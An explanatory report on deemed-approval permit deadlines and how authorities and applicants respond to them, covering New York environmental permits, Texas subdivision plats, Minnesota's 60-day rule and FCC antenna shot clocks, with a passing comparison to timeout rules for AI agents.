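# Clock-stopping, protective denials and other strategic responses to deemed-approval deadlines

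## How an automatic-approval deadline works

An authority that grants permits can leave an application unanswered for months. Some legislatures have responded with deemed approval, under which the law treats an application as approved if the authority does not decide by a deadline. The law firm Babst Calland describes a Pennsylvania case from June 2024 in which an applicant gained a zoning variance for a wedding venue on a farm because the zoning hearing board had not opened its hearing within 60 days. Some of these laws cover a single kind of permit, while New Hampshire's *N.H. Rev. Stat. Ann. § 541-A:29-a* applies, with exceptions, to applications before state agencies of every sort. Under the Hawaii Code (2011), agencies must set their own time limits for business and development permits, and an application generally counts as approved if the agency does not decide within the limit.

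Authorities have found ways to keep these deadlines from taking effect without deciding whether an application is sound. They find the application incomplete, ask for more information, obtain an extension or refuse it just before the deadline. Applicants have learned to exploit the deadlines. People who write timeout rules for AI agents face a similar design problem. These rules set what an agent does when the person or system overseeing it has not answered a request in time.

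### Why legislatures adopt deemed approval

An applicant can usually appeal a refusal, but has no decision to appeal if the local government never answers. As Overcash points out in *Rezoning should require a vote, not an expired clock*, a developer who is kept waiting goes on paying for idle land while offers of finance lapse, so a local government that never decides has in practice refused.

The usual remedy for a missed deadline, a lawsuit asking a court to order a decision, is weak. Gersen and O'Connell (2008), in *Deadlines in administrative law*, observe that courts can rarely dictate what a slow agency decides and can do little more than order it to act by some date, which amounts to another deadline. US federal courts also disagree about how readily to issue such orders. According to Sylvester (2024), in *Compelling Compliance*, some courts issue them automatically once an agency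 has missed a statutory deadline, while others treat the missed deadline as one factor among several. Sylvester also cites data showing that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress between 1995 and 2014, over half of the total. Most of those deadlines are for writing regulations, where agencies have more excuse for delay than with a single permit.

Suing an agency over a missed deadline does not always get the applicant a faster decision. US law gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to approve or disapprove an application for a generic drug, and Barr Laboratories had 23 applications waiting. By the FDA's own figures, it had taken 262 days on average in the past and expected to take between 389 and 669 days on some pending applications. In *In Re Barr Laboratories, Inc*, Judge Williams (1991) agreed that the agency was breaking the law but declined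 to order it to move faster. The FDA was short of staff after a scandal in its generic drug division, and an order for Barr would have put Barr at the head of the queue by moving every other company back one place.

That reasoning is hard to fault, and it means that a lawsuit helps an applicant least when delays are widespread. Deemed approval removes the court from the process. Approval is automatic once the deadline passes, so the applicant need not prove that the delay was unreasonable or that other applicants would not suffer. It also shifts the risk of delay from the applicant to the authority, which now loses something if it fails to act in time.

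An automatic-approval deadline does not give an overloaded authority more staff. The authority must pull people off other work or let projects through unexamined, and in the second case the harm falls on neighbours and the public, who had no part in the delay. How serious this is depends on what the authority was supposed to judge. Overcash, whose consulting firm works on development approvals, accepts deemed approval for permits that depend on objective standards, but objects to a bill passed by the North Carolina Senate in 2026 that would extend it to rezonings. Changing a zoning map is an act of lawmaking that requires a hearing and a vote by an elected board, and under the bill the map could change without a vote. Overcash proposes that a missed deadline instead trigger a refund of the fee, a compulsory vote and, if the board still does nothing, a fast lawsuit at the board's expense.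 Supporters of the bill can reply that a board will stall if it loses nothing by doing so, and Overcash concedes that this is a fair point.

### What can follow a missed deadline

Deemed approval is one of several default outcomes, meaning what happens if the authority's time runs out without a decision. In Barr's case the default was continued waiting. The 180-day deadline legally bound the FDA, but when it passed, the application remained pending and the agency could still approve or reject it.

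The default can also be refusal. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, describes a similar arrangement among what American lawyers call hammer provisions, penalties that take effect automatically when an agency is late. In 1984, Congress provided that certain ways of disposing of hazardous waste would become illegal unless the Environmental Protection Agency issued rules on them in time. Companies that wanted to keep using those methods therefore had a strong reason to press the agency to act. A 1990 food-labeling law instead made the FDA's own draft rules binding if the agency did not finish its rules within 24 months.

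Finally, the authority can lose its power to decide. Wu gives the example of public money that an agency may no longer spend after a certain date. This is usually a poor penalty when the deadline is meant to hurry an agency along, since, as Wu remarks, it releases a reluctant official from the task they were avoiding. Courts seldom read it into a law that does not state it. In Barr's case, the government cited a series of decisions about agencies that had missed deadlines, and Williams noted that all of them had rejected the idea that an agency loses jurisdiction by being late. Forfeiture makes more sense where the power is a veto over somebody else's project. US states, for example, lose their say over the water quality effects of a federally licensed dam if they take too long. The effect then comes close to deemed approval, except that it removes an obstacle without granting any approval,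 so the applicant may still need the licence itself.

### New York's permit clock

The date of a deemed approval depends on how long the authority has to decide, what event starts that period, what can interrupt it, and how it ends. In this report, "the clock" means all four parts together. New York's rules for environmental permits spell out each one.

New York's Department of Environmental Conservation issues permits for mines, waste facilities, work in wetlands and much else. In 1977 Governor Hugh Carey asked the legislature to rid this process of costly delays, and it passed the Uniform Procedures Act, according to *Empire State of Mind*, a paper from CEI, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. In the section headed *Legislative findings and declarations*, the legislature lists "fair, expeditious and thorough" review among its aims. Section 70-0109 of the Environmental Conservation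 Law, *Time periods for department action on permit applications*, sets the deadlines.

The department has 15 calendar days from the day it receives an application to mail a notice stating whether the application is complete. If it mails no notice, the application counts as complete. Once the application is complete, the main period begins, in which the department must mail a permit, a permit with conditions or a denial. This period is 90 days if there has been no public hearing, which the department's regulation *Final decisions on applications* shortens to 45 for minor projects.

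If the department misses that date, the applicant may notify the commissioner of the failure by certified mail, and the department then has five working days from receipt to mail a decision. Only if it misses this second deadline is the permit granted automatically, subject to the standard terms for permits of its type. An application for a major project that the department never opened would therefore be approved after 15 days, 90 days and about a week, or roughly 16 weeks plus mailing time for the notice. The department would have lost the chance to write conditions specific to the site.

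New York issues certain hazardous waste and air pollution permits in place of the federal government. These permits are not approved by default if that would conflict with the federal authorisation. No applicant can get a permit by default before paying the fees.

### Before the clock starts

Before the 90 days begin, the department can delay the process by sending an incompleteness notice, which must specify what required material is missing from the application. It can do this without deciding whether the project should go ahead. When the applicant supplies the material, section 70-0109 gives the department another 15 days to check the application, with no limit on the number of rounds. Three rounds would give the department 45 days, plus the time the applicant spent gathering documents, and the 90-day period would still not have begun.

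The regulation on this stage, *Departmental action on applications*, adds detail that mostly favours the department. An applicant who sends four of five missing items still has an incomplete application. Refusing to let staff inspect the site can also make an application incomplete. For permits that the state handles under delegated federal programmes, the department has 60 days for each check instead of 15. But the notice must list all the gaps that staff have identified, which makes it harder to hold an objection back for the next round. CEI, which mostly admires the act, still counts the department's discretion over completeness as a drawback, because it also gives the department discretion over when the clock starts.

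Applicants can also choose when to file, and under section 70-0117, *Special provisions*, they may file all the applications for a project at once. An applicant could submit a large batch in a week when the office is short-staffed. If the department then misses the 15-day deadline, it has to start the main period even if the applications are incomplete.

### While the clock runs

An interruption can either pause the clock or reset it. After a pause, which lawyers call tolling, the clock resumes and the days already used still count, whereas a reset starts the full period again. If the authority interrupts a 60-day clock on day 50, then when the interruption ends it has 10 days left if the clock was paused and 60 if it was reset.

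The difference between a reset and a pause grows with time. A reset on day 5 gives the authority five extra days, and a reset on day 59 gives it 59. An authority that can reset the clock therefore gains the most time by waiting until the end, whereas a pause restores no days whenever it comes. American courts draw the same distinction in time limits for bringing lawsuits. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chardon v. Fumero Soto* concerned a limit that started over after an interruption under Puerto Rican law. In a later case, which the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises in *Supreme Court Decides Artis v. District of Columbia*, the Court read "tolled" to mean that the period stops and then continues, "picking up where it left off".

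New York's law uses both resets and pauses. Each resubmission resets the 15-day completeness check. The 90-day period pauses while the department waits for an environmental impact statement that another agency is responsible for. *Final decisions on applications* requires this pause to begin at least 35 days before the decision is due, so the department has at least that long to read the statement when it arrives.

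A request for more information is the easiest interruption to abuse. Section 70-0117 lets the department ask for additional material at any time during its review if it needs the material to make a finding that the law requires, but the request does not extend any deadline. An applicant's failure to answer may, however, be a ground for denial. These rules prevent the department from using requests to delay a decision, but they also make denial more attractive, because a question still unanswered on day 85 gives the department no extra time.

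The department has two other ways to gain time during the 90 days: a public hearing and an extension. Under section 70-0119, *Public hearings*, it must decide by day 60 whether to hold a hearing, based on whether there are substantive and significant issues to resolve. The hearing must begin by day 90, but the section sets no deadline for it to end, and the department's decision is due 60 days after it receives the complete hearing record. An extension requires good cause and the applicant's consent. The consent requirement protects the applicant less than it appears to, because the department knows that an applicant who expects a denial on day 90 has a strong reason to agree.

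### The last day

A denial mailed before the deadline prevents deemed approval, just as a permit does. A protective denial is one issued mainly for that purpose, and not because the authority has judged the application unsound. Texas cities have issued them in bulk against plans for dividing land into lots. Barr similarly alleged that the FDA sometimes waited until the end of the 180 days and then provisionally "denied" applications on spurious technicalities. Williams made no finding that the technicalities were spurious, but if Barr was right, an embarrassing statistic or the prospect of a lawsuit was enough to prompt such denials even though the FDA faced no deemed approval.

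New York's rules make it harder for the department to deny an application just to prevent automatic approval, because it must explain a denial and base it on the standards for the permit or on other listed grounds. However, the applicant's warning letter changes the effective deadline, since the department has five working days after receiving it to act on the application. The letter guards against approval by oversight, but it also gives a department that has not reviewed the file one more chance to refuse it.

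The applicant decides when to send that letter, and section 70-0109 sets no deadline for it. Under *Final decisions on applications*, a letter with the wrong address, or without the application's identification numbers, has no effect. An applicant who meets these requirements holds a permit that no official has signed. Overcash warns that buyers, lenders and courts may want proof of when the clock began, whether anything paused it and which version of the application the approval covers. New Hampshire partly addresses this by requiring the agency to confirm a default approval in writing within 14 days of a request.

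If the department refuses in time, the New York applicant has 30 days to request a hearing before an administrative law judge, unless one has already taken place. The applicant has lost the automatic permit but can contest the decision and the reasons given for it.

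## Texas subdivision plats: blanket disapprovals and controlled filing dates

A plat is a surveyed map that shows how an owner will divide a tract of land into lots, streets and parks. In Texas, the owner generally needs local approval of the plat before recording it with the county clerk. Cities review plats inside their limits and in a belt of land around them, and counties review the rest. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 3699* (2023), as under earlier law, a city must approve a plat that satisfies the written requirements. Plats are therefore the kind of permit for which Overcash accepts deemed approval.

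Until 2019 a city had to "act on" a plat within 30 days of filing, and the plat counted as approved unless the city disapproved it in that time. If a city's ordinance sent plats to both the planning commission and the city council, each body had its own 30 days. Counties had 60 days. House Bill 3167, the Texas Legislature's *County and municipal approval procedure for land development applications*, replaced this wording and shows it as struck-out text.

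The complaint behind House Bill 3167 was that some authorities met the deadline without really reviewing the plat. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*, written for a House committee in 2019, records a suggestion that they were "simply denying the application with generic comments" that did not identify what was wrong. It does not name any cities or say how many applications were refused this way. *HB 3167*, a conference talk by a Fort Worth city attorney and a private lawyer (Ramos and Killen, 2020), mentions a related complaint that cities raised objections to the same application a second, third or fourth time.

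### House Bill 3167

The bill, which took effect on 1 September 2019, kept the 30-day period for cities and cut the counties' period to 30 days. It also replaced the duty to "act on" a plat with a duty to approve it, approve it with conditions, or disapprove it. An authority that attaches conditions or disapproves must give the applicant a written statement of each condition or reason. Each one must relate directly to the platting requirements, cite the law behind it, if any, and not be arbitrary. A plat counts as approved unless the authority disapproves it on time and in accordance with these rules, so a timely but vague refusal no longer prevents deemed approval.

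The committee's draft would also have outlawed reasons "intended to delay approval", according to the Texas Legislature, but the enacted text omits those words. Courts can compare the stated reason with the ordinance it cites, which is much easier than finding out why officials refused a plat, as the draft would have required.

After a city objects to a plat, the applicant may reply at any time, since the city may not set a deadline. The city then has 15 days to decide, and it can refuse only for reasons it gave before. Suppose a developer files a plat on 1 March and the city refuses it on 31 March for five reasons. If the developer replies on 10 May, the city must decide by 25 May and cannot add a sixth reason.

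Extensions are harder for a Texas city to obtain than for New York's environmental department. The city can get up to 30 more days only if the applicant asks in writing and the city agrees, and it may not "request or require" that an applicant waive a deadline. The ban on counties covers requiring a waiver but not requesting one. If an applicant sues over a refusal, the authority must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the refusal was lawful, and the court may not defer to the authority's judgment.

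A city that has not finished its review by day 30 can still issue a protective denial based on whatever real defects it has found so far. It cannot add others later, so it has a reason to list every conceivable objection in the first round. The city's silence also helps the applicant less in the second round, because the plat is automatically approved after 15 days only if the applicant's reply adequately addressed every objection, and somebody still has to judge whether it did.

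In July 2020 Senator Bryan Hughes wrote to the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, that local governments were still refusing or conditionally approving plats with comments that did not tell applicants what to revise. Paxton (2021), in *Opinion No. KP-0349*, replied that such comments break the law and that a plat refused in this way counts as approved. Hughes's complaint, as Paxton quotes it, gives no figures, and neither did the one from 2019, so we cannot tell from them whether the new law reduced the practice. A count of refusals would also be hard to interpret, because after 2019 a commission that would once have postponed a flawed plat usually had to refuse it or attach conditions. Refusals could therefore have risen even if cities were reviewing plats more carefully.

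An applicant with a vague refusal letter may also struggle to use the approval that Paxton describes. Before the plat can be recorded, it still needs either the city's endorsement or a certificate from the city stating that it failed to act in time. A city that believes it refused the plat properly has little reason to provide either, so the applicant will have to go to court unless the city changes its position.

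### Moving the work ahead of the filing date

The 30 days begin when the applicant files, so a city can gain time by controlling what counts as a filing and when applicants can file. Ramos and Killen describe cities that stopped accepting applications until they had amended their ordinances, accepted them only on certain dates, or required applicants to meet with staff or get studies or infrastructure plans approved before filing.

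Studies could add the most time. Hughes named drainage studies, traffic analyses, soil reports and letters from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) about changes to flood maps. According to a brief from the judge who heads Hunt County's government, a FEMA letter can take three to six months, several times as long as the 30-day review that follows. Hughes argued that the legislature had implicitly ruled out such requirements, since House Bill 3167 allows the 30-day period to be delayed for a certificate of groundwater availability, where one is required, and mentions no other document. Paxton disagreed because the law did not list everything an applicant must file or forbid other prerequisites, and he thought a court was unlikely to read a ban into it.

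Hunt County and the Texas Municipal League, which represents cities, told Paxton that some local governments had required these studies before 2019. Not all of the requirements were therefore devised to defeat the new deadline. They may also be practical. A reviewer who receives a plat without a drainage study has 30 days to refuse it for lacking one, and it may suit both sides better to have the study done first. However, no deadline limits how much time this adds for the applicant.

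Fixed filing dates are easier to justify. A planning commission that meets on the first Tuesday of each month sometimes goes five weeks between meetings, so a plat filed the day after one meeting could be approved automatically before the next. If the city accepts plats only on dates that fall within 30 days before a meeting, the commission can vote on each one in time. However, a developer who just misses a monthly filing date waits about a month for the next one and then up to 30 days for the decision.

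Ramos and Killen also explain that a local government's size matters because small ones often send plats to outside reviewers and then wait in a queue they do not control. The 15-day replies were also difficult for everyone. Ramos and Killen mention two ways of treating them, "one and done" and an "infinite loop of 15 day responses".

### Austin's rules

In August 2019, days before the bill took effect, Austin's city council voted 8-0, with two abstentions, to amend its land code. The Austin Monitor, a local news site, reported that Andrew Linseisen, assistant director of the city's Development Services Department, was worried about automatic approval rather than the length of the new period. The city already reviewed applications in 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days. But his department had aimed to be on time with 90 percent of applications, and the legislature had in effect raised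 that target to 100 percent.

Under the older law, too, a plat was approved if the city did not respond. Austin's department had a 90 percent target, so it probably did not see this as a serious risk. That fits the complaint that almost any response used to satisfy the deadline. The department had submitted its budget before the bill passed, so it had no new staff to help it reach 100 percent and changed its filing rules instead.

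In September, Linseisen described the new rules to members of the city's two land use commissions, the Austin Monitor reported. Staff had sometimes let developers file applications that failed the completeness check. "We've been pretty lenient," he said. "We're going to be more strict now." Developers also had to settle the land's zoning before filing a plat. If staff found that an application would need a variance (an exemption from the code), they would fail it at the completeness check and tell the developer to request a separate "project assessment".

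The 30-day review is supposed to determine whether a plat complies with the code, and a refusal on that ground needs a written reason and a citation. Because the variance rule made compliance part of the completeness check, Austin could turn a plat away before either the deadline or the rules on reasons applied.

Both commissions were due to hear Linseisen at the meeting. The commission that handles zoning and platting had a quorum, though its chair and vice chair were absent. The Planning Commission had only six of the seven members it needed for a quorum, so its chair cancelled its session. If its agenda had included plats with deadlines before the next meeting, they would have been approved without a vote.

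Commissioners would also have less time to prepare. If a meeting fell on the Tuesday after a Monday holiday, staff might not finish a recommendation until the day of the vote. David King, who chaired the session, said he liked to study applications beforehand, and residents who follow development would have less time too. Linseisen called the law detrimental to transparency. Staff would approve some simpler cases themselves, including changes to existing plats, to save the commission time.

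Officials objected that the rule against new reasons for disapproval could compromise safety. A developer might redraw a street in response to one comment and create a hazard that wasn't in the original plat. Council member Kathie Tovo said the restriction made it harder to protect future residents. Linseisen told the Austin Monitor that the city might have to deny such modifications outright instead of working through the problems with the developer as it usually did. If so, a rule meant to stop cities from repeatedly raising new objections would also discourage them from negotiating.

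These statements date from the law's first weeks, when Austin had received one new subdivision application under it. They show how officials planned to respond, but not how many applications later failed the stricter check.

### Site plans and request RQ-0488-KP

A site plan is a drawing of what an owner intends to build on a piece of land, such as buildings and parking. House Bill 3167 applied the 30-day deadline to any "plan or plat" and defined a plan as "a subdivision development plan", including a "site plan" and a "land development application". Read literally, the deadline covered much of the approval process for new buildings. Some cities read the definition more narrowly and left their site plan reviews outside the deadline. The definition was in a chapter about subdividing land, while these cities conducted their reviews under Chapter 211 of the Local Government Code, which deals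 with zoning.

The harshest accusation against the cities over that reading came from Representative Ryan Guillen, in a letter to Paxton that the attorney general's office numbered RQ-0488-KP (House Committee on Resolutions Calendars, *Request for written opinion concerning HB 3167 by Oliverson (86th Legislature)*, 2022). Guillen wrote that local governments had "intentionally misconstrued" the law in a coordinated effort and that the Texas Municipal League had coached them. He quoted Linseisen's remark, published in September 2019, that Austin's lawyers did not believe the bill applied to site plan approvals. He also recalled that the bill's author, Representative Tom Oliverson, had compared local review to a "never-ending honey do list".

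Guillen's evidence shows that cities adopted the narrow reading at about the same time and that their association had promoted it, but it does not show bad faith. A list that begins with "subdivision development plan" can fairly be read as covering only plans connected with a subdivision, and city lawyers could have read it that way without wanting to defeat the law. Guillen also relied on a change in how newspapers described the bill between June and August 2019, which is little evidence of anyone's intentions.

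In the letter, Guillen asked Paxton seven questions. Three were about whether the law applied to more than plats, and four were about how an applicant enforces a deemed approval, including whether a county clerk must record a plat accompanied only by a certificate that the deadline was missed. It is unclear what happened to the request. The only Paxton entry in *Subdivisions And Platting Requirements*, the Texas Attorney General's index of opinions on the subject, is a summary of his 2021 opinion. In 2023 the legislature settled the main question for cities by changing the law.

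### The legislature's replies

By 2023 the dispute had shifted to when the clock starts. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2023) reports complaints that cities were inconsistent about what made an application complete and when the 30 days began. House Bill 3699, which took effect that September, banned some of the cities' responses and made others lawful.

| City's response | Position after House Bill 3699 |
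|---|---|
| Refusing plats with generic comments | Ineffective since 2019, because the plat counts as approved |
| Requiring studies with an application | Banned unless state law explicitly allows the requirement |
| Strict completeness checks | Limited to a list that the city must publish |
| Accepting plats only on set dates | Expressly allowed |
| Mandatory meetings before filing | Not mentioned |
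| Leaving site plans outside the 30 days | Lawful, because the deadline now covers only plats |

The published list is the main protection for applicants. Each city must list every document it requires, every document must relate to something the platting law authorises, and an application that contains everything on the list is complete. A city has no authority over completeness beyond what the law explicitly grants. This limit should make it harder to fail a plat for needing a variance, and it gives developers an argument against compulsory meetings. But unlike some zoning and antenna rules, the bill sets no deadline for telling an applicant that something is missing.

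The Texas Legislature sided with the cities on filing dates. The platting law no longer prevents cities from using a "submittal calendar" that helps applicants comply with the approval process. The bill does not specify how often a city must accept plats. A calendar with very few dates might not meet the requirement to help applicants comply, but a developer would probably have to go to court to establish that.

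The cities also won on site plans. House Bill 3699 deletes the definition of "plan" and strikes the word from the 30-day rule. Neither chamber's version of the bill contained this change, so the Texas House of Representatives (2023) passed a resolution suspending its rules to let negotiators from the two chambers add it. Oliverson, one of those behind the 2019 law, carried another bill in 2023 with the same deletion, the Texas Legislature's *Approval of certain land development applications by a municipality or county*, so the change was not simply a defeat for that law's backers.

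Another change addresses the complaint about quorums. Before 2023, a city could let staff approve only minor plats and certain changes to existing ones, and staff had to refer any plat they would not approve to the commission or council. A city can now let staff decide any plat, and applicants can appeal a refusal to the commission or council. A city that delegates these decisions no longer risks an automatic approval because too few commissioners turned up, but residents lose the chance to follow the decision at a public meeting.

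The bill also lets an applicant and a city agree on several extensions in a row, each of up to 30 days. The 2019 law had capped the extra time at 30 days in total. The applicant still has to make the request. This is better than a refusal for a developer who needs time to fix a drawing, but a city could also use extensions to keep a plat waiting for months by hinting at a refusal.

Going to court became less financially risky for owners. If a city fails or refuses to approve a plat that meets the requirements, the owner can ask a district court to order the city to issue the approval documents. An owner who wins recovers legal fees, but a city that wins recovers its fees only if the court finds the case frivolous. This partly answers Guillen's questions about enforcement, although an owner must still go to court if the city won't cooperate.

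House Bill 14, also of 2023, lets an applicant turn to a third-party reviewer once a city or county is 15 days past its deadline, according to the law firm Winstead's *2023 Texas Legislative Update* (2023). The project therefore still gets a review rather than automatic approval. Winstead questioned whether outside engineers would be willing to do the work, what they would charge and whether there would be enough of them. The remedy adds little for an ordinary plat, which already counts as approved if a city has ignored it for 45 days.

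The two acts of 2023 are also poorly coordinated, because House Bill 14 borrowed its definition of "plan" from the platting chapter and House Bill 3699 deleted that definition. In 2025, a bill on third-party review, the Texas Legislature's *The authority of certain persons to obtain third-party review of plats*, would have added a new definition that included site development plans. BillTrack50's page *Texas House Land and Resource Management Committee* lists the bill as dead.

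A city considering a moratorium on development could previously stop accepting subdivision applications from the fifth business day after it published notice, before holding the required hearings. The Texas Legislature (2025) passed a bill that removes this temporary moratorium and requires two public hearings at least 30 days apart before the city council can adopt a full one.

Legislators remained divided over how much time cities need. Hopper's *H.B. No. 1322* proposed giving cities of fewer than 10,000 people 90 days to decide on a plat, which would have helped those that rely on outside reviewers. By contrast, the Texas Legislature's *The approval of subdivision plans and plats by a municipality*, another 2025 bill, proposed applying the same 30-day deadline to construction drawings, traffic analyses, drainage reports and every other document needed for a final plat.

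## Zoning and antenna permits: incompleteness notices that restart the clock

Minnesota's law on zoning permits and the federal rules on antenna permits both set a deadline for telling an applicant that an application is incomplete. A city that sends this notice in time can stop or restart the clock. If the notice is late, the clock keeps running even though the application has gaps. Texas gives its cities no such deadline for plat applications. For a few kinds of permit, California has agencies treat an application as not yet received while they study its environmental effects.

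### Minnesota's 60-day rule

Minnesota Statutes' *Time Deadline for Agency Action* (2025), which dates from 1995, covers written requests relating to zoning, septic systems and a few other matters. It binds cities, counties and state agencies. If the agency does not deny a request within 60 days, the request counts as approved. The rule excludes subdivision plats, the subject of the Texas dispute, but Minnesota's courts have read "relating to zoning" broadly. In *Revisiting Minnesota's 60-Day Rule and building permit applications*, Nagorski describes how they have applied it to a certificate for altering a historic building and to a driveway permit from the state's transport department. She argues that it may also cover some building permits, although most cities and lawyers assume otherwise.

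The 60 days begin when the agency receives a request containing everything, including the fee, that is required by law or by a rule or policy the agency has already adopted. An agency therefore cannot invent a requirement after seeing an application it dislikes. If something is missing, the agency has 15 business days to say so in writing. As Burkett explains in *Land Use Decisions*, that notice ends the clock, and a new 60 days begin when the applicant reapplies with the missing information. Burkett advises cities to check applications as soon as they arrive.

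This resets the clock, but only early in the review period. An agency that sends its notice on the last permitted day recovers about 21 days, while one that first finds the gap on day 30 recovers none and has to approve or deny the application as it stands. However, the statute doesn't limit the number of notices or expressly confine a second notice to the gaps named in the first. Texas, by contrast, confines a city's second refusal of a plat to its earlier objections.

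A Minnesota agency, such as a city, seldom needs an incompleteness notice to gain time, because it can extend its own deadline. It can add up to 60 days to the original 60, for a total of 120, if it writes to the applicant before the first 60 days end, gives reasons and states the length of the extension. Anything longer needs the applicant's approval. The agency does not have to show unusual circumstances, and needing more time is reason enough, according to Griffin (2022) in *"60-Day Rule" Deadline for Certain Agency Actions*, a brief for the Minnesota House of Representatives. In New York an extension requires the applicant's consent, and in Texas the applicant has to ask for it.

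If another law or a court order requires a process that the agency cannot finish in time, the deadline also moves, to 60 days after that process ends. Griffin gives the example of an environmental review triggered by a citizen petition. A city cannot gain time by declaring a moratorium after it receives an application.

### A failed vote as a denial

Minnesota's statute treats a failed motion to approve a request as a denial, provided that the members who voted against it state their reasons on the record. The applicant may submit the same request again immediately, so such a denial resembles one without prejudice. Without this rule, if a six-member council split 3-3 on a motion to approve a variance on day 58, the variance could be approved automatically two days later.

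In Minnesota, a council that denies a request must give the applicant written reasons before its time runs out, and these must match what members said at the meeting. A late written statement does not automatically approve the request, according to two Minnesota Supreme Court decisions that Griffin cites. In one of them, from 2007, the city had stated its reasons aloud in time. In Texas, by contrast, a timely denial without proper written reasons has counted as an approval since 2019.

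A Minnesota council can therefore issue a protective denial at short notice by voting and giving some reasons aloud. A court may later overturn the denial. Courts judge it on the record the city had at the time, and Burkett warns that they do not accept neighbourhood opposition alone as a reason.

### Le Sueur County's solar permit

In 2020 a Minnesota county lost a permit dispute over when its clock had started. Bradley's *Minnesota Automatic-Approval Rule Secures CUP and Saves Solar Project*, a law firm's account of the case, reports that USS Water Town Solar applied to Le Sueur County for a conditional use permit on 14 January 2019. The county marked the application complete and put it on its website. In early February it emailed the developer about two changes to the site plans that it wanted before it would consider the application. The developer made them on 6 February.

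On 28 February the county wrote that it was extending its review by 60 days from 15 March, which made the new deadline 14 May. The county voted to reject the project on 28 May, and the developer replied that it already had its permit.

The county argued that the clock had not started until 6 February, when it received the revised plans. By that count, the first 60 days ended on 7 April and the extension on 6 June, so the vote was on time and the date in the letter was a clerical error. The Minnesota Court of Appeals disagreed. The county had called the January application complete, and 15 March is exactly 60 days after 14 January. The county also had not tried to correct the supposed error during the extension. The judges accepted that they should read the time limit narrowly to avoid automatic approvals, but they could find no reading that made the denial timely.

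If the original site plans lacked something its rules required, the county could have avoided this outcome by sending an incompleteness notice by the first week of February. Otherwise, it could have held its vote two weeks earlier. Residents who opposed the project lost because of what the county had written on an application and in a letter, neither of which concerned whether the site suited a solar farm.

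### Federal deadlines for antenna permits

US cities and counties decide where wireless companies may put antennas, but federal law limits how long they can take. The Spectrum Act of 2012 requires a local government to approve changes to an existing tower or base station that do not substantially alter its dimensions, such as replacing one antenna with another. For other wireless equipment, the Communications Act requires a decision within a "reasonable period of time". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defined that period in days in 2009. In 2018 it added shorter periods for small wireless facilities, whose antennas are no larger than three cubic feet each and often hang on poles.

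The industry calls these periods shot clocks. The FCC's *Wireless Facility Modifications* (2021) sets the shot clock for changes to existing towers, and FindLaw (2025) reproduces the rule that contains the other four.

| Application | Days to decide | Last day for first incompleteness notice | Effect of that notice | If the authority misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to an existing tower or base station that is not substantial | 60 | 30 | Pause | Deemed approval |
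| Small facility on an existing structure | 60 | 10 | Reset | Lawsuit |
| Small facility on a new structure | 90 | 10 | Reset | Lawsuit |
| Larger facility on an existing structure | 90 | 30 | Pause | Lawsuit |
| Larger facility on a new structure | 150 | 30 | Pause | Lawsuit |

All five clocks start when the company submits the application, whether or not it is complete. For the last four, the clock also includes any period before filing that the authority requires. A compulsory preliminary meeting therefore counts toward the city's deadline, whereas in Texas such a meeting can delay a plat without using any of the city's time.

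Suppose a company applies to put a small antenna on an existing pole, and the city reports a missing drawing on day 10. If the company takes 20 days to supply it, the 60-day clock restarts from zero on day 30 and ends on day 90. If the clock had only paused, it would have ended on day 80. The reset adds at most ten days, because the city must send the notice by day 10. A city reviewing a large new tower has longer to check the application, but its clock only pauses. If it sends its notice on day 30, it has 120 of its 150 days left when the company replies.

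The rules also restrict what an authority may ask for. For the four clocks under the Communications Act, a notice must identify each missing document and the regulation that requires it. For changes to an existing tower, a city may request only what it needs to judge whether the change qualifies for the fast procedure, and may not ask the company to show that the antenna is necessary.

If the company's reply is inadequate, the authority can pause the clock again by saying so within ten days. The clock does not reset a second time, even for small facilities. The second notice can only cover items from the first. The days the authority spends checking a reply count toward its deadline, unlike in New York.

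### Denying an application because it is incomplete

An authority that has missed its chance to stop the clock can still refuse the application. The FCC's *Build America* (2025) describes a case in which Extenet, a company that installs wireless networks, applied to Cambridge, Massachusetts. The two sides agreed to extend the clock, and on its final day the city denied the application as incomplete. In 2020 a federal district court found that this did not violate the FCC's timing rules. The court reasoned that a city that fails to send an incompleteness notice within ten days can no longer stop the clock but can still deny the application.

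If other courts follow this reasoning, the limits on incompleteness notices protect applicants much less than they appear to. A city that finds a missing document on day 45 of 60 cannot pause the clock, but it can refuse the application on day 60. The company would then have to file again or sue. Filing again starts a new 60-day period, so the refusal would delay the company longer than the forbidden notice would have. Cities are less able to do this with changes to existing towers, because they must approve any request that qualifies.

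A late objection is not always a tactic. RCR Wireless reported on an early dispute over the 30-day limit, in which local governments told the FCC that they sometimes needed information from third parties, such as the Federal Aviation Administration, and could not make those parties hurry. CTIA, the trade association for wireless companies, replied that the rules for pausing a clock are an integral part of what makes its length reasonable. That is fair for the deadline as a whole, but it does not help a city that is still waiting for another agency after the 30 days have passed.

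### After a missed antenna deadline

Only requests to change existing towers can be deemed approved. The approval takes effect only when the company notifies the authority in writing, after the period has expired, that the request has been granted by default. Unlike the warning letter in New York, this notice gives the authority no extra time to refuse.

If a city misses the deadline under any of the other four clocks, the company has 30 days to sue. The court is supposed to presume that the delay was unreasonable, but the city can try to justify it. When the FCC adopted the clocks for small facilities in 2018, it considered deemed approval but decided that a "straightforward case" in court would be enough. A federal appeals court upheld that decision in 2020.

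Courts have differed on whether to order permits immediately. In 2022 a court ordered the town of Colonie, New York, to approve an AT&T application immediately and issue every permit. A year later, another court ruled that Berkeley, California, had failed to act on a Verizon application in time. But it declined to issue an order and postponed deciding on a remedy until it had resolved a separate claim, so Verizon still had no permit.

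State law can be harsher on the authority. The FCC cites an August 2025 decision in which a federal appeals court held that, under a Virginia statute, a local government that misses its deadline can no longer act at all.

A city's risk from receiving many requests at once also depends on whether a missed deadline leads to deemed approval or a lawsuit. A company may put any number of small facilities into a single application, and the authority may not refuse to accept it. The deadline is the same as for one facility, or 90 days if the batch mixes new and existing structures. A city that receives an application to put facilities on 60 existing poles therefore has 60 days to decide on all of them.

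A city that cannot keep up can currently argue in court that the usual period was too short for that batch. Deemed approval would take away that argument, at least until the permits took effect, and a company could gain a permit for every pole because the city was short of staff for two months. Batches are also risky for the company, because the clock applies to the whole application and a drawing missing for one pole appears to reset the time for all 60.

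### The rulemaking of 2025

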